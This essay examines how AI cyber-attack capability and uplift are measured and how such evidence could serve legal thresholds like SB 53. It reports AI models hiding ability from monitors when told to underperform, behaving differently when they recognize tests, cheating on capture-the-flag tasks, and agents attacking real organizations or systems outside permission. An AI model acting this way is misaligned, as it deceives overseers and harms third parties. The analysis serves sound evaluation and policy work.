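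Open-weight models are also improving on these tests. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 shortly before its developer released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out with open weights in November. On three new ranges with better security than The Last Ones, it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

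### Time horizons

A score of 60 percent means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the tasks were. Testers can instead report a time horizon, which measures the model's ability in human working time. They estimate how long each task would take an expert, then find the task length at which the model succeeds with a chosen probability.

A common way to do this is to fit an S-shaped curve to the results:

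P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time an expert needs, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. At the 80 percent horizon, P is 0.8, so (t / h)^b = 1/4. If b is 1, a model with a 50 percent horizon of four hours has an 80 percent horizon of one hour. A law that used time horizons would therefore have to specify the success rate.

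AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures time horizons at an 80 percent success rate. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. This means the model would succeed four times out of five at tasks that take an expert, not the model, 16 minutes, if they resemble the institute's narrow tasks.

In November 2025, the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. A 16-minute horizon would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

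The institute could no longer say how much better newer models were, because the longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Experts were timed on just over a third of the tasks, and the other times are estimates. These time horizons are good evidence that models improved very fast until the spring of 2026, but the tasks are too easy to distinguish between later models.

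### Errors that make a model look weaker

Elicitation is the use of tools, prompts and computing budget to bring out a model's full ability in testing. Weak elicitation lowers the score. AISI measures time horizons with a simple scaffold (the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of its work) so that it can compare models over several years, and it acknowledges that this understates the models' abilities. Outside testers also have little time to improve their methods. AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra for its Zero Energy tests from November 10 to 13, while a criminal group can refine its tools for months.

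A computing budget that is too small has the same effect. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures time horizons. GPT-5.5 did not reliably solve one of the six longest tasks under that limit, but it succeeded on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. On the earlier ranges, models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

Repeated attempts raise scores too, though less than they would if tries were independent and tasks equally hard. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 percent of tasks on the first try and 68.7 percent within four, while GPT-6 Astra went from 88 percent to 99.2 percent. Under those assumptions, Sol would have solved 96 percent within four tries. A published score is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers state how many tries they allowed.

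A model may also recognize that it is being tested and hold back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers instructed the model to underperform, it could do so without the company's monitors catching it. This doesn't show that the model would choose to hide its ability, but a low score from a model that can do so might understate what it can do, and reading its written reasoning might not reveal this. In tests of good behavior, a model that recognizes the test may instead behave better than usual and so look safer than it is.

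A model's abilities can improve after testers finish. The Mythos Preview that completed Cooling Tower was a later version of the same model, not a new release. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on November 5, 2026, introduced a version of Astra with extra training in security work. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the specialized version scored 48.5 percent on ExploitGym, compared with 42.4 percent for Astra two months earlier. It also built working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same tools. OpenAI gave the specialized model only to approved defenders, but anyone can give an open-weight model similar training.

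Safety rules for the tests may now lower some scores. AISI used to give agents open internet access because real attackers have it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, on July 28, 2026, staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems and found that some agents had acted against real people and organizations. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most testing around October 1 with tighter limits on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The limits are plainly justified, but a model tested under them may look weaker than one tested before July.

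### Errors that make a model look stronger

Leaked answers raise a model's score without improving its ability. Developers usually publish the repair when they fix a flaw, so the model's training data may have included it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, but the model scored 39 percent on the tasks from June to August 2026. Sol's score fell further, from 78.5 to 11.5 percent. The newer tasks may be harder, so leaked answers may not explain the whole drop, but a perfect score on old flaws is weak evidence that a model can exploit new ones.

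Models also look for answers during a test, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on capture-the-flag puzzles with set rules, and all five sometimes tried to cheat. The institute defined cheating as any action that served the task's goal but was outside its scope or explicitly prohibited. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of cases (The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*), and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 12.6 percent of tests (Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026)). If testers check only whether the flag is correct, they will credit a model with skills it did not use. But finding a shortcut can also be a hacking skill, so testers should report these cases separately instead of counting them as failures.

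Tests probably overstate a model's abilities most by leaving out live defenders. On AISI's earlier ranges, nobody watched for intruders, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had better security but still no team watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. In a real company, staff might have disconnected the affected machines within an hour.

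Irregular's results suggest that it matters whether a test range includes defenders. Between Sol and Astra, the average success rate on its short tasks rose from 85 to 100 percent for finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51 to 52 percent for evasion. A model that can break into almost any unmonitored network may still get caught when defenders are watching. But many small organizations have nobody monitoring their networks at night, so a range without defenders may represent them quite well.

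### Safeguards on or off

AISI switched off Astra's cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy tests. The results therefore overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the public version, but may be close to what someone could do after stealing the model or bypassing its safeguards.

Testing with safeguards on has the opposite fault, because a good safety score holds only until somebody finds a bypass, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. The right setting depends on the legal question. A regulator who wants to know how well a developer must guard a model's weights should look at results with safeguards off. A regulator deciding whether to suspend a public service needs both results, and evidence of how long a determined user would take to get past the safeguards. For an open-weight model, only the results with safeguards off matter much, because users can remove the safeguards.

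### What a score can settle in law

Scores are useful for ranking models. The American center CAISI judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the Chinese open-weight model, released in June 2026, had cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February. A regulator could use such comparisons to decide which models need a closer look, provided the testers gave each model the same tools and budget.

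A successful test proves that a model can carry out a step of an attack. The Zero Energy results show that a model can take over a carefully designed network with no human help, so a developer could no longer argue that SB 53's condition about human oversight describes something models cannot do. A failed test proves much less, because the model might have succeeded with a larger budget or better tools. Neither result measures how much damage an attack would cause, and taking over one simulated network does not show that a model can cause $1 billion in losses in a single incident.

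Even a good test may not settle whether a model fits a verbal definition. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold, which refers to "hardened" systems. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". Both can be right, since the testers attacked different systems and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. In a dispute over a suspension, though, the developer would cite Irregular and the government would cite AISI.

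Uplift is harder to establish than ability because a model's score doesn't show what an attacker could do without that model. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that gap measures uplift only for an attacker who would otherwise have left Sol to work alone. For a gang of skilled hackers, the time or money that Astra saved would be a better measure.

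Running an open-weight model on the same test supplies part of the baseline and shows how quickly that baseline changes. In July, a month after Mythos 5 came out, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. By December, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three of AISI's ranges. Measured against Kimi, the uplift from Mythos 5 on those ranges had almost disappeared, although Mythos 5 was no less capable. Kimi's release does not affect the baseline if a statute excludes other AI models from it, as SB 53's exclusion for public information does.

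### What a benchmark in a statute would need

American agencies have no settled method for measuring uplift. The closest thing to one is a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which NIST announced on November 24 and opened for comment until February 22, 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST now uses in place of "AI". NIST has also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is the name used in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) by NIST, NSA and CISA.

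A benchmark with legal consequences would need fixed test conditions, including the tools, the computing budget, the number of attempts and whether safeguards are on. A budget in dollars would be better than one in tokens, because attackers care what an attack costs. To measure uplift, testers would also have to run the same tasks with the statute's baseline, such as skilled people using ordinary hacking tools.

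The number of runs also matters. If a law applied to any model that succeeded in more than half its attempts, six successes in 10 would not settle whether a model was covered, since its true success rate could be anywhere from 26 to 88 percent. Sixty successes in 100 would narrow that range to about 50 to 70 percent. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 100 runs would cost roughly $17,000, a trivial amount for a frontier developer.

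Keeping the tests up to date is more difficult. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of the Zero Energy range, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." A test that every leading model passes can still work as a coverage trigger, because it separates those models from weaker ones, but it can't help regulators decide which of the leading models to suspend. Legislators should therefore describe the ability that concerns them and let an agency choose and replace the tests. The agency could run several older models on each new test and use their scores to set a threshold that means roughly the same as the old one.

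A legal threshold would also change developers' incentives. A company selling a model to security teams wants a high score, and OpenAI advertised Astra's score of 100 percent on ExploitBench. If a high score brought audits or a possible suspension, the same company would benefit from a low one. It could leave hacking out of the model's training, which might be a good result, but it could also train the model to fail the official test.

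An agency could make it harder for a model to fail on purpose by keeping the tasks secret, as the NSA does, and by using flaws discovered after the model's training ended. Testers could also train a copy of the model further on similar tasks. A sudden jump in its score would suggest that the model already had the ability. To do this with a closed model, testers would need the developer's cooperation, so a statute would have to require it.

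Finally, the law would have to specify when a developer must test again. A single test before release would not have covered the later version of Mythos Preview. Testing after every small change would be excessive, but an agency could require a new test after substantial further training, or when new tools let the model work much longer without help. For open-weight models, the agency would have to do the retesting itself, because the people who improve them may have no connection to the original developer.

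## From test scores to added harm: trials with people and evidence from real attacks

A test score doesn't measure how much harm a model adds in the real world, so researchers have also run trials with people, built risk models that turn test scores into expected losses, and examined real attacks.

### The ideal experiment

In an ideal experiment, researchers would recruit several hundred attackers, from beginners to professional criminals, and randomly assign them to work with or without the model. If people chose for themselves, the better hackers might all choose AI, and researchers would mistake their skill for the model's effect. Everyone would attack copies of the same network for the same length of time while security staff tried to stop them. The difference between the two groups' success rates would be the uplift. A third group would use last year's model or a free open-weight one,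 so researchers could tell how much the new model adds to what attackers already have.

Such a trial needs many people. Suppose 10 percent of attackers succeed without the model and 20 percent succeed with it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers need about 200 people per group. If the rates are 1 and 2 percent, they need about 2,300 per group. Professional criminals won't sign up, and researchers may not attack real hospitals, so the existing trials use volunteers and practice targets.

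### Trials with chatbots

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports an early trial that Meta researchers ran with 62 employees. Each person spent an hour attacking a practice target with only the internet for help, then an hour on a different target with Llama 3 405B. Inexperienced participants completed 39 phases of the attacks with the model and 32 without it, while experts completed slightly fewer with it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Everyone used the model second, so practice or tiredness may also have affected the results.

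RAND, a nonprofit research organization, ran a larger trial for the UK's AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part, half of them with AI tools. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attempted three chains of attack steps, and nearly all participants failed the harder chains with or without AI.

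On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI. Most of these estimates were not statistically significant, but they don't rule out real uplift. With 40 novices in each group, for example, researchers would miss a real rise in the completion rate from 20 to 38 percent more than half the time.

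Safeguards also held some participants back. Half of those with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40 percent of that half needed at least three more tries. An attacker running a modified open-weight model would not have this problem.

### Trials with agents

RAND's results were out of date before they appeared. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. Participants in the earlier trial had up to eight hours. The prompts to Claude Code contained no real hacking knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process stalled.

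The retest had no control group, but the first trial provides a rough comparison. Almost nobody in that trial finished the harder chains without AI, and now anyone who can install Claude Code can finish them. A novice's uplift on those tasks is therefore close to 100 percentage points. The tasks had no active defenders, so the uplift on real networks must be lower.

In *Beyond Automation*, a trial published in November 2026, Yu, Zhang and colleagues matched 40 people in pairs by their experience of penetration testing, which is authorized hacking to find weaknesses. They randomly chose one member of each pair to work with Claude Code, an AI agent, running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network, in which only an outer zone was reachable from the internet.

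Thirteen of the 20 people with the agent got into the internal network, compared with 3 of the 20 without it. The uplift was 50 percentage points, although with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 70. The person with the agent also found more weaknesses in 18 of the 20 pairs, but the highest individual score went to someone without it.

When the researchers ran the agent alone, it found 22 weaknesses, more than the average assisted person, but never reached the internal network. It kept working on one application in the outer zone, while 12 of the 13 people who got inside had gone through a different one. A single failed run proves little, since 7 of the 20 assisted people also failed. But some participants succeeded after telling their agent to stop what it was doing and try something else, which suggests that human direction helped.

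The trial also produced evidence about accidents such as Case C. Fifteen of the 20 people with the agent tested systems they had no permission to test, compared with two of the 20 without the agent. Yu and colleagues counted 505 such actions in the first group and 8 in the second.

It is less clear whether novices or experts gain more. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes NeuroGrid, a three-day contest in which 120 teams with AI agents completed challenges at a higher rate than 958 teams without them. Mitchell's (2026) *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones, the opposite of what RAND's figures suggest. But the teams chose which category to enter, so the AI teams may have differed from the others in ways other than their tools.

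These trials all compare having AI with having none, so they don't measure what a new model adds for someone who already has an older one. They also leave out much of a criminal's situation. A real gang can spend months on a victim, could make a lot of money, and may already own good tools. It also has to avoid the police and collect a ransom, and none of these trials tested whether AI helps with that.

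### What a biology trial says about hacking

AI models' high scores on written biology tests do not show that they make people better at laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks over 39 sessions with either an AI model or just the internet. Together, the tasks represented a method of producing viruses. In the AI group, 5.2 percent (four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent (five people) in the internet group. AI helped modestly with some intermediate steps.

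The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. It is better evidence that a model with good test scores won't necessarily turn novices into competent laboratory workers.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI did better on computer-based biology tasks than novices without it. On many tests, however, they did worse than the AI models alone, perhaps partly because they didn't rely on the models enough.

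That obstacle largely disappears when an agent does the hacking. A laboratory novice still has to handle the samples, but an agent can type every command itself, as it did in RAND's retest. The biology result is therefore some evidence about chatbots that advise a hacker, but very little about agents that replace one. It may still apply to parts of an attack that need a person, such as bribing an employee or laundering a ransom.

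### Risk models that break an attack into steps

A trial measures success on a practice target, not damage to society. To estimate damage, researchers build risk models that multiply four quantities:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They estimate each quantity with and without AI, and the difference between the two yearly losses is the added harm. The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting in, gaining control and moving through the network, so small improvements compound quickly. If an attack has six steps and each works 63 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 6 percent of the time. If AI raises each step to 73 percent, the attack succeeds 15 percent of the time.

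*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) applied this approach to criminals who attack large companies. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) extended it to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change each quantity in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For all nine scenarios, the researchers used an AI model to simulate experts. Both the human and simulated experts based their estimates on the hardest tasks that an AI model could solve in two hacking benchmarks.

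In the ransomware scenario, ten criminal groups each make 200 attacks a year without useful help from AI. About 6.4 percent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim roughly $800,000 in ransom and recovery:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

Suppose that AI raises both the number of attempts and the chance of success by half. These increases are invented, but the range for the number of groups comes from the simulated experts, who put it between about 4 and 58 for attackers using the AI of late 2025. The table varies only the number of groups.

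| Scenario | Groups | Attacks per group | Chance of success | Yearly loss | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 6.4% | $102 million | – |
| With AI, same number of groups | 10 | 300 | 9.6% | $230 million | +$128 million |
| With AI, low estimate of groups | 4 | 300 | 9.6% | $92 million | −$10 million |
| With AI, high estimate of groups | 58 | 300 | 9.6% | $1.34 billion | +$1.23 billion |

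Depending on the value of one uncertain input, the estimated effect of AI ranges from a small reduction in harm to an increase of more than a billion dollars. Part of that range is due to uncertainty about how many groups exist. If 58 groups had been active before AI, the baseline would also be higher, and AI would add $742 million in harm instead of $1.23 billion.

When Murray and colleagues let all the inputs vary, 90 percent of the results fell between $9 million and $1.75 billion a year. The human experts expected much larger increases from AI than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion of the method, one of them calls the reliance on two benchmarks "probably the main limitation". The estimates are more useful for identifying which facts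 the experts disagree about, so that a regulator could pay for better evidence on them.

### Yearly losses and single disasters

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate that public access to a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to global losses. They started from an outside estimate of $500 billion in current losses, which could be several times too high or too low, and set most of the other inputs by their own judgment. An estimate of yearly losses also doesn't show whether one incident could cause more than $1 billion in damage, which is the test in SB 53.

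Their calculation also assumes that AI doesn't help defenders. If defensive AI cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from common attacks such as phishing, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of a defensive benefit. The 58 people in the study raised fewer false alarms about phishing emails and missed fewer network intrusions when they had AI help.

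Even $30.7 billion is far above $1 billion, but Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is loose because most of their total comes from many small attacks.

The risk model in Halstead and Righetti's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026) is a better fit. It covers worms that destroy data as they spread, like NotPetya. Two such worms caused at least $1 billion in damage between 2009 and 2025, so Halstead and Righetti put the historical chance of another at about 13 percent a year. They argue that the main obstacle for less skilled attackers is writing an exploit that spreads through widely used software without anyone clicking on anything.

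In a pilot survey, cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters considered a scenario in which an open-weight AI model without safeguards let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write such an exploit within three months. The median expert's estimate of the chance of a $10 billion worm in 2026 rose from about 12 percent to 41 percent. The median forecaster's rose from 5 percent to 15 percent. The two groups roughly agreed on how much AI would multiply the risk, but the experts' final figure was almost three times the forecasters'.

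Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, and the last ended in January 2026, before Mythos Preview. Halstead and Righetti now find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model at Mythos Preview's level would meet their condition. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro may be at that level, but AISI's cyber ranges don't test whether a moderately skilled hacker could use it to write a worm, so somebody should run a trial that does.

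### What real attacks can tell us

Developers can see how people use the models they host, so their threat reports are the most direct evidence from real attacks. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. It said such attacks would otherwise have needed a team. The report describes in detail what the model did, as does the one on that year's espionage campaign. But the claim about needing a team is Anthropic's judgment, and it had no comparison group to check it against.

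A developer also chooses which cases to publish and sees only the misuse on its own service. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer, nobody else has a record of it. We can therefore tell from the reports that misuse happens, but not how common it is.

Government agencies can draw on secret intelligence, but they usually publish judgments instead of figures. In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of hacking more effective by 2027, but that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before then. The intrusion at Hugging Face 14 months later was a laboratory accident, not a criminal's attack, but it makes the judgment about automated attacks look too cautious.

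In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) observes that cyber operations have rarely had the broad, lasting effects that people predicted, partly because attackers lacked enough experts. He expects AI agents to relieve that shortage. If he is right, the small number of past disasters may be a poor guide to future risk, though his argument is a forecast rather than a record of harm.

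Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

A steady 1.4 percent of a doubled total is twice as many exploited flaws, or about 1,400 instead of fewer than 700. This increase is still weak evidence of added harm, because attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against ten thousand, and the count doesn't record whether they used AI. Many of the new entries also come from defenders, whose repairs raise the count of flaws while making software safer. *Cyber Superstorms*, a newsletter article, reports that Mythos found 271 flaws in one release of the Firefox browser, which contributed to 423 security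 fixes in April 2026.

Loss figures have the opposite fault of leaving out the many victims who never report an attack. The FBI's figure of $16.6 billion for 2024 is about a thirtieth of the $500 billion global estimate. The two cover different places and costs, so under-reporting explains only part of the gap. But a risk model's results will differ greatly depending on which figure it starts from. Failed attacks are even harder to count, and without that count nobody can calculate a success rate.

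Even perfect records would not show what losses would have been without AI. If ransomware losses doubled in a year, the cause could be AI, higher ransom demands or a new criminal group. Researchers could look for natural experiments, such as the weeks in June 2026 when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. A fall in attacks during that time would suggest the model had been helping criminals. Because criminals could switch to other models, the size of the fall would reflect how much more Fable 5 helped them than their realistic alternatives did. However, a few weeks is probably too short to distinguish any effect from normal variation in crime.

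### Which legal tests the evidence could meet

| Legal test | Most useful evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024: an attack "significantly more difficult" without a covered model | Trials with and without AI | A comparison group using smaller models |
| SB 53: "foreseeable and material risk" of an autonomous attack | Tests of agents working alone | An estimate of the damage from a single incident |
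| FRONTIER Act: non-public help with a cyber weapon | Trials of exploit writing | Proof that the same help was not publicly available |
| FRONTIER Act: "present or impending" catastrophic risk | Hacking tests and intelligence about attackers | A reliable estimate of the chance of a catastrophe |

The trials with people fit SB 1047's first test well, because both concern how much harder an attack is without AI. They fit SB 53 poorly, because the large uplift that Yu and colleagues measured went to people directing an attack, and SB 53 probably excludes human-directed attacks. SB 53 probably also excludes an attack in which a person uses a model to write an exploit and then releases a worm, since the model assisted with the attack but did not carry it out. This is the kind of billion-dollar cyberattack for which researchers have the most relevant risk model. The FRONTIER Act might cover the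 model's assistance as help with a cyber weapon.

A numerical threshold would be easier to test. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists several from company frameworks, including the AI company Magic's threshold of a tenfold cut in the cost of attacks. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework proposed a threshold of a more than twofold time saving on key hacking tasks, but the company later dropped it. Novices in RAND's trial were 2.2 times as fast with AI, which would have narrowly exceeded OpenAI's threshold if a larger trial had confirmed the result.

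The conclusion may also depend on whether a law counts total or added damage. Suppose the gang in Case B broke into 65 percent of the companies it tried, and would have broken into 15 percent without AI, as in the trial by Yu and colleagues. Its 40 successes imply about 62 attempts, about 9 of which would have succeeded anyway. The attacks did $1.2 billion of damage, of which AI added about $920 million. SB 53's threshold applies to the total damage to which a model materially contributes, so a regulator would not have to subtract the damage the gang would have done without AI. The same attacks would not meet a threshold of $1 billion in added harm.

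### Who should bear the burden of proof

When the evidence is this thin, the outcome of a dispute often depends on who has to prove what. Lawyers distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the burden of persuasion, which decides who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

Developers should bear both burdens where the only consequence is more testing or a published plan, because they know their models best and a mistake does them little harm. Some already accept a version of this rule. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having a High level of biological capability even though the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold.

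For a suspension, however, the government should carry the burden of persuasion. It should have to show that the model can perform the dangerous steps in realistic tests and that those steps could plausibly lead to a covered harm. If developers instead had to prove that a model added no serious risk, they would almost always fail, because even a trial with several hundred people cannot rule out a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe.

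The duty to produce evidence should still fall mainly on the developer. If missing evidence always counted against the government, a developer would be better off never measuring uplift. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that policymakers require developers to report the uplift their models may provide. Large companies can afford to measure it. Yu and colleagues paid their 40 participants 1,000 yuan each, less than $6,000 in total. Experienced professionals would charge more, but even a trial a hundred times as expensive would cost very little compared with training a frontier model.

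A reporting rule would also have to specify how developers present their results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers lack specific guidance on how to express risk estimates without hiding the uncertainty. A law could require a range instead of a single figure, a stated baseline, and a list of the inputs that affect the estimate most. In the ransomware example, a developer would have to disclose that its estimate depended largely on a guess about the number of criminal groups.

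When a party withholds evidence, courts can assume that the evidence would have hurt its case. A judge or hearing officer could do the same with a developer that refused to run a required trial. If the developer ran the trial and found that its model added little to what attackers could do with a free model, the government would have to explain why a suspension would still prevent much harm.
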